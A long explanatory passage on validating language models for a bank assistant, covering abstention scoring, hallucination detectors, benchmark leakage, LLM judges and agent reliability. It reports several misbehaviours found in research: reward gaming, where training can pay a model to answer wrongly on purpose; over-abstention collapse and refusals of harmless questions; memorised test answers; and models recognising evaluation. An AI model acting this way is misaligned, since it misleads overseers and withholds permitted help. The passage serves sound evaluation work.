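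The penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking of models. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models from 2025 the SimpleQA test of factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Each left the rest unanswered. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, it scores −210 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −46. Both would have scored higher by never answering. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini always to give its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Only about 9% of the extra guesses were right, so it had been sensible to leave those questions unanswered.

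Kalai and colleagues propose stating in the question how answers will be scored, so that a model can adjust to the stakes. The four leading models they tested abstained more when the stakes were higher, but all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points. Customers rarely say how serious a mistake would be, so the bank has to specify this in the assistant's instructions.

### Prompts and stated confidence

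Prompting is the cheapest remedy, and a bank can use it on a model it rents. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to give a confidence level with each answer, listed some principles about honesty, and told them the payoff would be 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. On questions about little-known facts, the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%, but the share of questions it answered also fell, from 97% to 56%.

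The researchers also made the model guess on the questions it had declined to answer. They found that it had withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones, so its abstentions were fairly selective. But asking it for a confidence level and dropping the least confident answers worked slightly better for this model, with 32% wrong when the same share of questions was answered.

Models do not seem to use these payoffs to calculate whether to answer. When Zong and colleagues raised the announced penalty from 1 to 100, GPT-5 mini's error rate hardly changed (42% and 43%), although a model that maximised its score would then have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut the error rate to 29%, but the model still answered some questions even though abstaining would have scored more than any answer. A bank should therefore test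 what a prompt does and not assume that a stated threshold of 90% makes answers 90% reliable.

Stated confidence is often far too high. In *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), all twelve models tested, several of them old by now, were overconfident on SimpleQA, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 49 to 84 percentage points. Wu and colleagues averaged the scoring rule above over every value of t. A right answer with stated confidence s then earns s, and a wrong one earns

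s + ln(1 − s)

A model loses 0.32 points for an error made at 60% confidence and 3.62 points for one made at 99%, so a few very confident errors can ruin its score.

Recalibration can correct a model's stated confidence. If answers given with 95% confidence are right only 20% of the time on a set of test questions, software can replace 95% with 20% from then on. In the five models Wu and colleagues tried, this reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy to between 1.5 and 6 points. But the models' scores rose only to about zero, the score for never answering, because their answers were seldom right and recalibration doesn't change the answers.

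### Training a model to abstain

Developers can build the same incentives into reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They gave 1 point for a right answer, deducted 1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know". The table gives their results for Qwen-3-4B. The last column is a separate calculation that scores the same results with a 3-point penalty.

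| Reward for "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score per 100 questions if an error costs 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training, option not offered | 67.5% | 32.5% | – | −30 |
| −0.5 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% | −57 |
| −0.25 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% | −40 |
| 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% | −25 |
| 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 17 |

In the last row, the trained model gave 22 fewer wrong answers and 20 fewer right ones per 100 questions than the original model. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, but not if a wrong answer only wastes a few seconds of the user's time. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points between rows could be due to chance.

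This training can easily make a model decline to answer too often, as happened with the other model, Granite-3.3-2B. It declined 78% of the questions with a reward of 0 and all of them with a reward of 0.3. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" early in training.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain how a model can stop answering even questions it gets right. Suppose most training questions are too hard, so that answering loses points on average. Training then makes the model less willing to answer, and because the same internal numbers affect all questions, it also becomes less willing to answer the easy ones. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which ought to pull it back. But if a is the model's chance of answering, both the reward's push and this pull are multiplied by

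a × (1 − a)

That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000. At that point, almost nothing makes the model answer more or less often. Its average score has still risen from below zero to zero, which looks like progress on a chart.

The researchers tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 500 questions that it could mostly answer. Within ten training steps, its typical chance of answering one of them fell from 100% to below 1%. When they forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In a comparison run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the chance of answering stayed at 100%. A larger model's chance of answering fell just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers had chosen a mix of questions on which constant answering would lose points, so the result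 is a warning about that situation and does not show that all abstention training fails.

GRPO, a common training algorithm, can also change the penalty for wrong answers without the developer noticing. It compares a group of replies to the same question and rescales their scores by how much those scores vary. If all but one of the replies are abstentions, the rescaling removes the effect of the penalty's size. A penalty of 4.5 points, which should make a model answer only when it is more than 82% confident, then works like a penalty of 1 point, and the threshold drops to 50%.

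Some developers try to prevent collapse by adjusting the reward during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), on models that search for information, sets the basic reward for declining at 1 minus the model's estimated chance of being right. Declining therefore earns 0.7 on a question that the model gets right 30% of the time, but only 0.2 on one that it gets right 80% of the time. A further term applies when the model declines too often. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also varies the reward, and its method beat a fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets without lowering accuracy.

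Che and colleagues instead propose having the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and applying a confidence threshold only once the model is in use. The confidence report earns 1 − (y − c)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This rewards honest reports, but a model can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. A model that is right 30% of the time and says so earns 0.79 on average, while one that deliberately answers wrongly and reports 0% earns 1. Training therefore needs an additional reward of more than 1 point for each right answer. With both rewards, the small model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The researchers took the confidence from the model's internal numbers, so they have not shown that confidence stated in words would work as well.

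A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate selector to decide which answers to release. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* On trivia questions, using the selector instead of the model's own recalibrated confidence raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. They also tried to improve the model itself through reinforcement learning, but found no consistent gain.

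Terven and colleagues had calibrated the selector only on the trivia questions, and it did much worse on a second set taken from Google searches. In that set, 43% of the released answers were wrong, and the system would have scored higher by releasing none. A bank that sets a threshold using mortgage questions should recheck it before using it for credit card questions.

### Answers tied to documents

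Many of these errors arise because a model answers from memory. A retrieval system instead splits the bank's documents into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a customer asks a question, the system finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers from these passages, ideally with a link to each. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* presents retrieval from pre-approved sources as one of several layers of protection and notes that it makes refusal safer when the evidence is missing.

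Retrieval can fail at each step. The software may find the fee for car loans when the customer has a mortgage, or find last year's price list. It may also find the right passage, but the model may then misread it. The bank should keep the retrieved passages with each answer, since search errors and reading errors need different fixes.

The best-known measurement is from 2024 and is now out of date. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 legal questions to research tools that search databases of cases and statutes. Some vendors had advertised hallucination-free citations. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. The second kind can be more convincing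 than an answer with no citation because it may link to a real case.

Newer tests suggest that relevant but incomplete documents are a particular danger. Hailey Joren and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google's small Gemma model answered 10% of questions wrongly when it had no documents and 66% when it had documents that lacked the necessary information. Without documents, it had usually declined to answer. The leading models' results on Vectara's longer articles showed that even a complete document doesn't prevent unsupported claims.

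Sources can also disagree. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave GPT-4o-mini ten questions, each with two contradictory sources, and the model followed one of them every time. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient stopped this, but also made the model decline one of ten answerable questions. The test was very small and the model dates from 2024, but a bank can easily repeat the test with an old price list and a new one.

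### Semantic entropy

After a model writes an answer, a detector estimates whether it is false. One approach is to ask the model the same question several times, since a model that is guessing will often give different answers. But correct answers also vary in wording, even when their meaning is the same, as with "Paris" and "It's Paris".

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by comparing meanings. Their software collects ten answers to the question. Another language model checks each pair, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The software then calculates how spread out the answers are across the groups. In the simpler version of the method, if pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

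−Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ)

Suppose six of the bank assistant's ten answers mean that the fee is 2%, three mean 1% and one means 3%. The entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The bank sets a cutoff and holds back the answer when the entropy is above it.

For a longer reply, the software breaks the text into separate claims. For each claim, it writes questions that the claim would answer, then measures the entropy of new answers to those questions. Without these steps, it could count a change of topic as uncertainty.

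Farquhar and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of a task and a 2023 model, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, and a version that ignored meaning averaged 0.69. The software can also group answers incorrectly, as when it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and flagged a correct reply.

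### Errors that stay the same

Agreement shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. If the bank's price list is out of date, all ten answers will give the old fee and the entropy will be zero. The same happens when a model has learned a common misconception. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they come from the same model with the same mistaken information.

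Hintsanen tested a filter that combined agreement between answers, stability when the question was reworded, and the share of an answer's words that also appeared in the documents. On the questions with contradictory sources, it let through 7 of GPT-4o-mini's 10 unsupported answers. The model had consistently repeated one source in closely matching words, so its answers scored well on all three signals.

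### Detectors that read internal activity

Some detectors use the model's internal numbers instead of repeated answers. A developer collects answers that people or software have marked as true or false, records the model's internal numbers as it writes them, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the true answers from the false ones. The probe then estimates the probability that each new statement is false. It adds almost no computation, whereas semantic entropy requires the model to generate about ten extra answers.

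In 2025 Oscar Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model was still generating text. On Llama 3.3 70B their probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. An earlier probe in the Farquhar study averaged 0.69 and did worse on question types missing from its training data. Better labels probably contributed to the newer result, since Obeso and colleagues used web searches to check each name or date separately.

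Work in 2026 used models' internal activity to decide whether they should answer. Che and colleagues derived their confidence reports from a probe that read the model's internal state after the question, and Nguyen and colleagues found that small models lean less towards answering when a question has no answer. A probe can in principle catch an error that a model makes consistently, if the model's internal state differs when its knowledge is weak. But it can't detect a false fact that the model learned in the same way as true ones. It also needs access to the model's internal state, which a bank renting a model usually lacks.

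### Checking each claim against a source

Checking a reply against an outside source can expose an error that the model makes every time. The software splits the reply into single claims, finds the relevant passage for each, and uses a model to classify whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. Suppose the assistant writes, "The early repayment fee is 1%, and you can repay at any time without notice." The policy may support the fee but not mention notice. A single verdict on the whole sentence could hide the fact that the second claim is unsupported.

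Sewon Min and colleagues used this approach in 2023 and found that Wikipedia supported only 58% of the claims in biographies that ChatGPT wrote. That figure is for an old model, but the method is still useful because it shows which parts of a reply are unsupported.

The checker must compare meaning, since "a fee applies" and "no fee applies" share most of their words. If its source is an outdated price list, it will approve an outdated fee. It also misses omissions, because it examines only what the reply contains. If the assistant correctly states the fee but leaves out an exemption for customers in hardship, every claim passes and the customer may pay money she doesn't owe.

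### How many flags are real errors

Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged answers, or about 30%, are real errors, because correct answers far outnumber wrong ones and some are flagged by mistake. Another 10 errors remain among the 865 unflagged answers. The detector is still fairly strong, since its AUROC would normally be at least 0.85, higher than semantic entropy's average in the 2024 study.

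If the bank blocks every flagged answer, it prevents 40 errors but also withholds 95 correct answers. If staff check the flags instead, they will see more than two false alarms for each real error, and reviewers who rarely find anything tend to read less carefully. The bank could also have the assistant search again or show the customer the original passage. Either option does less harm when the flag is wrong.

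When a model makes fewer errors, a smaller share of the detector's flags are real errors. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the same detector flags 8 of them and 99 correct answers, so 7% of its flags are real errors. A bank can't work this out from an 80% catch rate alone, so it should ask the vendor how many flags to expect on its own customers' questions and what share will be real errors.

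### After release

Testing before release can't cover every question, and the documents, customers and model all change afterwards. The bank therefore needs to keep checking a random sample of real answers, including unflagged ones, against its current policies.

A small sample can make a model seem more reliable than it is. In *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*, a project on Alzheimer's treatments, researchers checked 50 of a language model's classifications of research abstracts by hand. Experts agreed with 82% of them, and the researchers found no fabrications. But a model that fabricated 5% of the time would have about an 8% chance of producing none in 50. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 1%, the bank would need about 300 randomly chosen answers with no errors.

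Customer reports help find individual problems but can't give an error rate, because a customer who believes a false answer has no reason to complain until it causes her a problem. Jake Moffatt learned that Air Canada's chatbot was wrong only when he asked for the refund. The bank should make reporting easy and also search its complaints and refund requests for cases where the customer acted on the assistant's advice.

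Software can continuously check that each cited document exists, is the current version and contains any words quoted from it. Checking that each case existed would have caught the invented ones in *Mata v. Avianca*. A person still has to judge, at least for a sample of citations, whether a genuine source supports the claim.

For some facts, it is safest not to let the model state them. For example, the assistant can write the sentence about the early repayment fee while ordinary software inserts the amount from the bank's database. The bank can also limit the assistant to products it has been tested on, and send questions about hardship or legal disputes to staff. These limits reduce what the assistant can do, but customers lose less than they would with a model that declines questions unpredictably.

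When the bank finds a false answer, correcting the document or prompt protects only future customers. Suppose the assistant quoted a 1% fee for a week after the bank had raised it to 2%. The bank should stop the assistant from answering questions about the fee, search the logs for everyone who received the old figure, and tell them. It should honour the lower fee for customers who relied on that figure, or compensate them. It should then add the question to its test set and rerun the set whenever it changes the documents or the vendor changes the model.

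## Validating general-purpose models, 2021 to 2026

A large test set can still misrepresent how well a model works if the data record the wrong outcome or come from the wrong place. The best-known case is Epic Systems' model for scoring hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic supplies records software to more than half of US hospitals, and hundreds of them were using the model before outside researchers had checked it properly.

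### The Epic sepsis model

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's model against the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The researchers found 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these, or 12%, involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case.

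Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already and rarely needs an alert.

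Michigan's figure did not apply everywhere either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside studies of the same model with results ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

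In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, higher than the old version's at every site. But the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis patients was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff, it would have missed many more sepsis patients. Even with a cutoff set for each site, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The researchers also had to leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because those patients became ill within the first hour and had no blood count yet.

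### Why language models are harder to validate

Epic's model at least suited classical validation, because it had one purpose, it produced a number, and hospitals could later find out who had developed sepsis. None of this is reliably true of a general-purpose language model, and its vendor can change it.

The invented bank may intend its assistant to answer questions about fees, but customers will also ask it about divorce, fraud and a dead parent's account. A validator can't test every use. An overall error rate means little because it depends on the mix of questions. The validator needs a separate rate for each important kind of question.

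Text is harder to compare than numbers. Two letters can give the same advice in nearly entirely different words, or opposite advice when the only difference is that one says "may" and the other says "must".

Many questions have no single right answer. If a customer who has lost her job asks how to handle her loan, two experienced advisers may recommend different things, and nothing that happens later will prove one of them right. The bank therefore cannot backtest this advice as it would a default forecast.

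The vendor can also replace the model. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google, used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing the test questions for their study, *Humanity's First Exam*. Before they began their main tests, Google retired that model and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A bank that had tested only the old model and was still sending requests to it would have received answers from a model it had never tested.

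### Test questions that models have already seen

A validator who can't backtest a language model may turn to the vendor's benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and it works only if the model hasn't already learned the answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways a model can learn them. Developers collect training text from the web, which includes copies of benchmarks and blog posts explaining the solutions. They may also train on similar questions or deliberately add the test. A filter that removes only exact copies will miss a paraphrase.

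OpenAI gave up on a popular programming benchmark partly for this reason. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from public software projects, and a model passes if its code satisfies tests it can't see. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. OpenAI also had engineers review 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct code for not using a function name that the task never mentioned. These tests favored models that had seen the original fix, because those models would know the name.

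*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a way to detect such leaks in base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples from a benchmark and one new question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out test questions that were not in the prompt, word for word and with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of one set of programming problems, including a misspelling of "example". The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong.

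| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The correction may be too harsh, since a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised, or too mild, since a model can learn a question without reproducing it.

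The same researchers tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a finished model, on 89 programming tasks and altered versions of them. Its success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the altered tasks may have been harder, but that would not easily explain the model's response when asked to list the instructions for a task about writing four-part harmony. It listed four vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked but the instructions never mentioned.

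### Selective reporting and misleading names

A developer can also mislead buyers with genuine scores by publishing only the best ones. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

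Reporting only the best score from several versions of a model overstates its performance, even if the versions are equally good. Suppose ten identical models take a test on which luck typically moves a score by 2 points either way. The best of the ten scores will be about 3 points above the models' true level on average. A bank makes the same mistake if it tries ten prompts on the same questions and reports the best result. It can avoid this by testing the winning prompt again on new questions.

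A benchmark's name can also be misleading even when its scores are sound. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. The reviewers assessed construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it claims to measure.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---:|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78% |
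| Gives evidence that the test measures that ability | 53% |
| Compares models with people | 32% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Names like "reasoning" can also overstate what a benchmark measures. GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems, tests reading comprehension and arithmetic along with logic, so a high score is good evidence of ability in school maths but weaker evidence of reasoning in general. Exams written for people can also be poor tests of models. An exam that bans calculators will use easy numbers, so a model that passes may still fail on the untidy figures in a customer's bank statement.

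The lack of statistics matters when a buyer compares two models. Suppose one gets 85% of 200 questions right and the other gets 80% of a different 200 right. The 5-point gap could easily be chance. The buyer would need about 1,000 questions per model to be reasonably sure that the first was better.

The review covers papers published up to 2024 and leaves out many benchmarks that companies released themselves. When two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but not uncertain enough to explain the shortage of realistic tasks and error margins.

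### Language models as graders

People can't read tens of thousands of answers after every update, so validators often use a second language model, called a judge, to grade them. The judge reads the question, the answer and usually a list of criteria, then gives a mark or picks the better of two answers.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) summarises known biases in LLM judges. Position bias favours an answer because of where it appears, verbosity bias usually favours longer answers, and self-preference favours the judge's own writing.

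Some of these biases have faded. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that position bias had almost disappeared from the five 2026 language models it tested. Verbosity bias remained in all five, and the tone of an answer and appeals to authority also affected their verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured very little verbosity bias in 21 judges, but it used only one set of grading instructions. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. A bank can check its own judge by padding some correct answers with harmless filler and seeing whether the marks change.

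Self-preference is harder to measure. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. One way to account for this is to compare a judge's scores for its own answers with the scores other judges give them. On one dataset in *UDA* (2025), the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models scored their own answers lower than other judges did.

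Adding a second judge helps less than one might expect, because two judges that agree may have made the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

Validators therefore need people to mark a sample, which also lets them correct the judge's score. If θ is the true share of correct answers, s is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and α is the share of wrong answers it accepts, then the share it accepts overall is

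q = sθ + α(1 − θ)

and rearranging gives

θ = (q − α)/(s − α)

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and accepts 84% of the assistant's answers overall. The assistant's true accuracy is then (0.84 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or 80%.

The reliability of the result depends on the human marking. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that grading more answers automatically can't remove uncertainty about the judge's own error rates. If the bank based the 40% on just 50 wrong answers, the real figure could be anywhere from about 26% to 54%, and the assistant's accuracy anywhere from 84% down to 73%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing a confidence interval that covers sampling error in both the automatic grades and the human marking.

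A judge can often agree with people and still be useless. If 80% of the assistant's answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer will agree with people 80% of the time.

### Consistency across repeated attempts

Accuracy is an average over many answers, so a model with high accuracy can still give a particular customer a wrong answer. A reliable model gives acceptable answers every time, even when customers word the question differently or conditions change.

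Kelly and colleagues measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. A model passed a group only if it answered every variant correctly four times out of four.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
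| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

These five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries. The drop was larger for lower-ranked models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on all 16, though about 4 of those points came from refusals to answer harmless questions.

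About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, which matters to a bank whose assistant reads scanned pay slips. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its pass rate for groups of maths and symbol questions from 97.5% to 55.1%. A bank that lowers this setting to save money should therefore repeat its tests.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the questions are not typical of everyday use. People got 91% of the original questions right on a single try. Nobody tested whether they would be right every time, so the study can't show that people are more consistent than the best models.

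### The arithmetic of repeated success

If a model succeeds 90% of the time and each run is independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9⁸ = 43%

If a job has eight steps that must all go right, a model would have to succeed at each step 98.7% of the time to finish the job 90% of the time.

Repeated runs are often not independent. If a model always handles 90% of cases correctly and always gets the other 10% wrong, the chance of eight successes on the same case is still 90%. GPT-6.2 Astra is closer to this pattern. Its single-try score was 97.8%, so with independent errors it would have gotten all 16 tries right only 70% of the time. The actual figure was 92.4%, because it tended to fail the same few questions repeatedly. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns against multiplying the success rates of separate parts of a system without evidence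 that they fail independently.

Asking a model the same question twice and comparing the answers catches many random errors, but it misses errors that the model repeats. A validator can find those in advance with the right test question.

A model can pass every test and still fail in use. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So 300 trials without a failure rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, but the rate could still be just below 1%, which would mean almost 100 failures a day at 10,000 outputs a day. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, the bank would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Asking one question 300 times doesn't count as 300 trials of the assistant, because it tests only that question.

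### The reliability of agents

These problems become more serious when a model acts as an agent, carrying out a series of steps such as looking up a booking and issuing a refund. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used one benchmark of general research tasks and another of airline customer service, and ran every task five times. To measure consistency, they took the share p of successful runs for each task and averaged

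(2p − 1)²

over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36 on that task. One that always fails scores 1, because it is perfectly consistent, so a buyer has to read this measure together with accuracy.

Accuracy had risen much faster than reliability. Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. The agents' stated confidence had become better calibrated, but consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well when the researchers made their tools fail, but many were more sensitive to changes in wording. For example, an agent might handle "cancel my subscription" differently from "end my plan".

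These results may already be too pessimistic. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right in 49.7% of groups, and Fable 5.2 did so in 73.7%. This is a large gain between successive versions, but the tests used single questions rather than long tasks.

An average is also a poor measure of the worst failures. Most of an agent's mistakes are harmless, but a few, such as deleting a customer database, can be disastrous. Rabanser and colleagues therefore left safety out of their overall score and reported it separately. In the customer-service tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

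Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Including the faulty tasks made agents look less accurate and more overconfident, because the answer key marked some correct work as wrong.

Some models also show signs of recognising when someone is testing them, which makes good test results weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use.

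### Testing the whole system with private questions

Since nobody can validate a general-purpose model for every use, validators test one system in one use. For the invented bank, the system includes the model, the prompt, the policy documents, the search software, the reasoning setting and the officer who signs the drafts. A vendor's benchmark score can help the bank decide which models to try, but it doesn't cover the rest of the system.

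The bank can start with real questions from its call centre, sort them by subject, and sample each subject separately so that rare but serious ones get enough tests. For each question, staff write down what a good answer must include and what it must not say. An answer about early repayment, for example, might have to give the fee and mention the hardship exemption, in any wording. OpenAI's review shows that such criteria can be flawed because they require one particular wording or something that wasn't asked for, so two people should first try them on sample answers. The bank should also run each question several times and in several wordings.

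The test questions should stay private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and withheld the rest, and OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately. A bank has to send its questions to the vendor's model to run the test, so it needs the vendor to agree not to train on them. The bank's own developers can also spoil a test by adjusting the prompt until the model answers those particular questions correctly. Validators can prevent this by hiding some questions from the developers and regularly replacing a portion of them.

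### Releasing a system in stages

A private test can't reproduce everything customers do, so a careful organisation limits the harm while it learns. It can start by running the new system silently on real cases and comparing its output with staff decisions. When the four health systems switched to Epic's new sepsis model, they kept the old one running in the background, which let the researchers compare both on the same patients.

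Next, the bank might have staff approve each of the assistant's answers, then let it answer simple questions from a small share of customers, and only later widen its use. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring an agent to reach minimum scores for consistency and safety before it leaves the pilot stage. They also argue that the standard should rise with the agent's independence. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be useful to someone who checks its work, but is unacceptable if nobody does.

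Each stage has to be long enough to reveal the failures that matter. A pilot of 300 conversations will probably miss a fault that affects one customer in 1,000.

### Vendor updates and drift

If a vendor offers fixed, dated versions of a model, the bank can choose one and decide when to switch to another. Before it switches, it should run the same tests on both versions and compare the results question by question.

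| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old version right | 440 | 20 |
| Old version wrong | 25 | 15 |

The score rises from 460 to 465, which could easily be chance. But the new version fails 20 questions that the old one answered correctly. If several of those concern hardship, the bank shouldn't switch yet. Answers also vary without any update, so the bank should first run the old version twice to see how many answers change.

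Not every change comes with an announcement. A short set of fixed questions, run every day, can reveal an unexpected one.

Customers change as well, and the bank can track this with the population stability index, grouping questions by topic as it would group applicants by score. Suppose questions about fees fall from 50% of the total to 30%, hardship rises from 10% to 30%, and everything else stays at 40%. The index is 0.32, which counts as a large shift. The overall error rate from the original tests no longer applies, and the bank needs more test questions about hardship, although the index doesn't show that the answers have become worse.

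### Triggers for withdrawal

Managers who depend on a system will usually find reasons to keep it running, so the bank should decide in advance under what conditions it would stop using the system. The figures below are examples.

| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly check of 300 random answers | 8 or more wrong | Stop the assistant and investigate |
| Tests of a new model version | More failures on hardship questions than normal variation explains | Stay on the old version |
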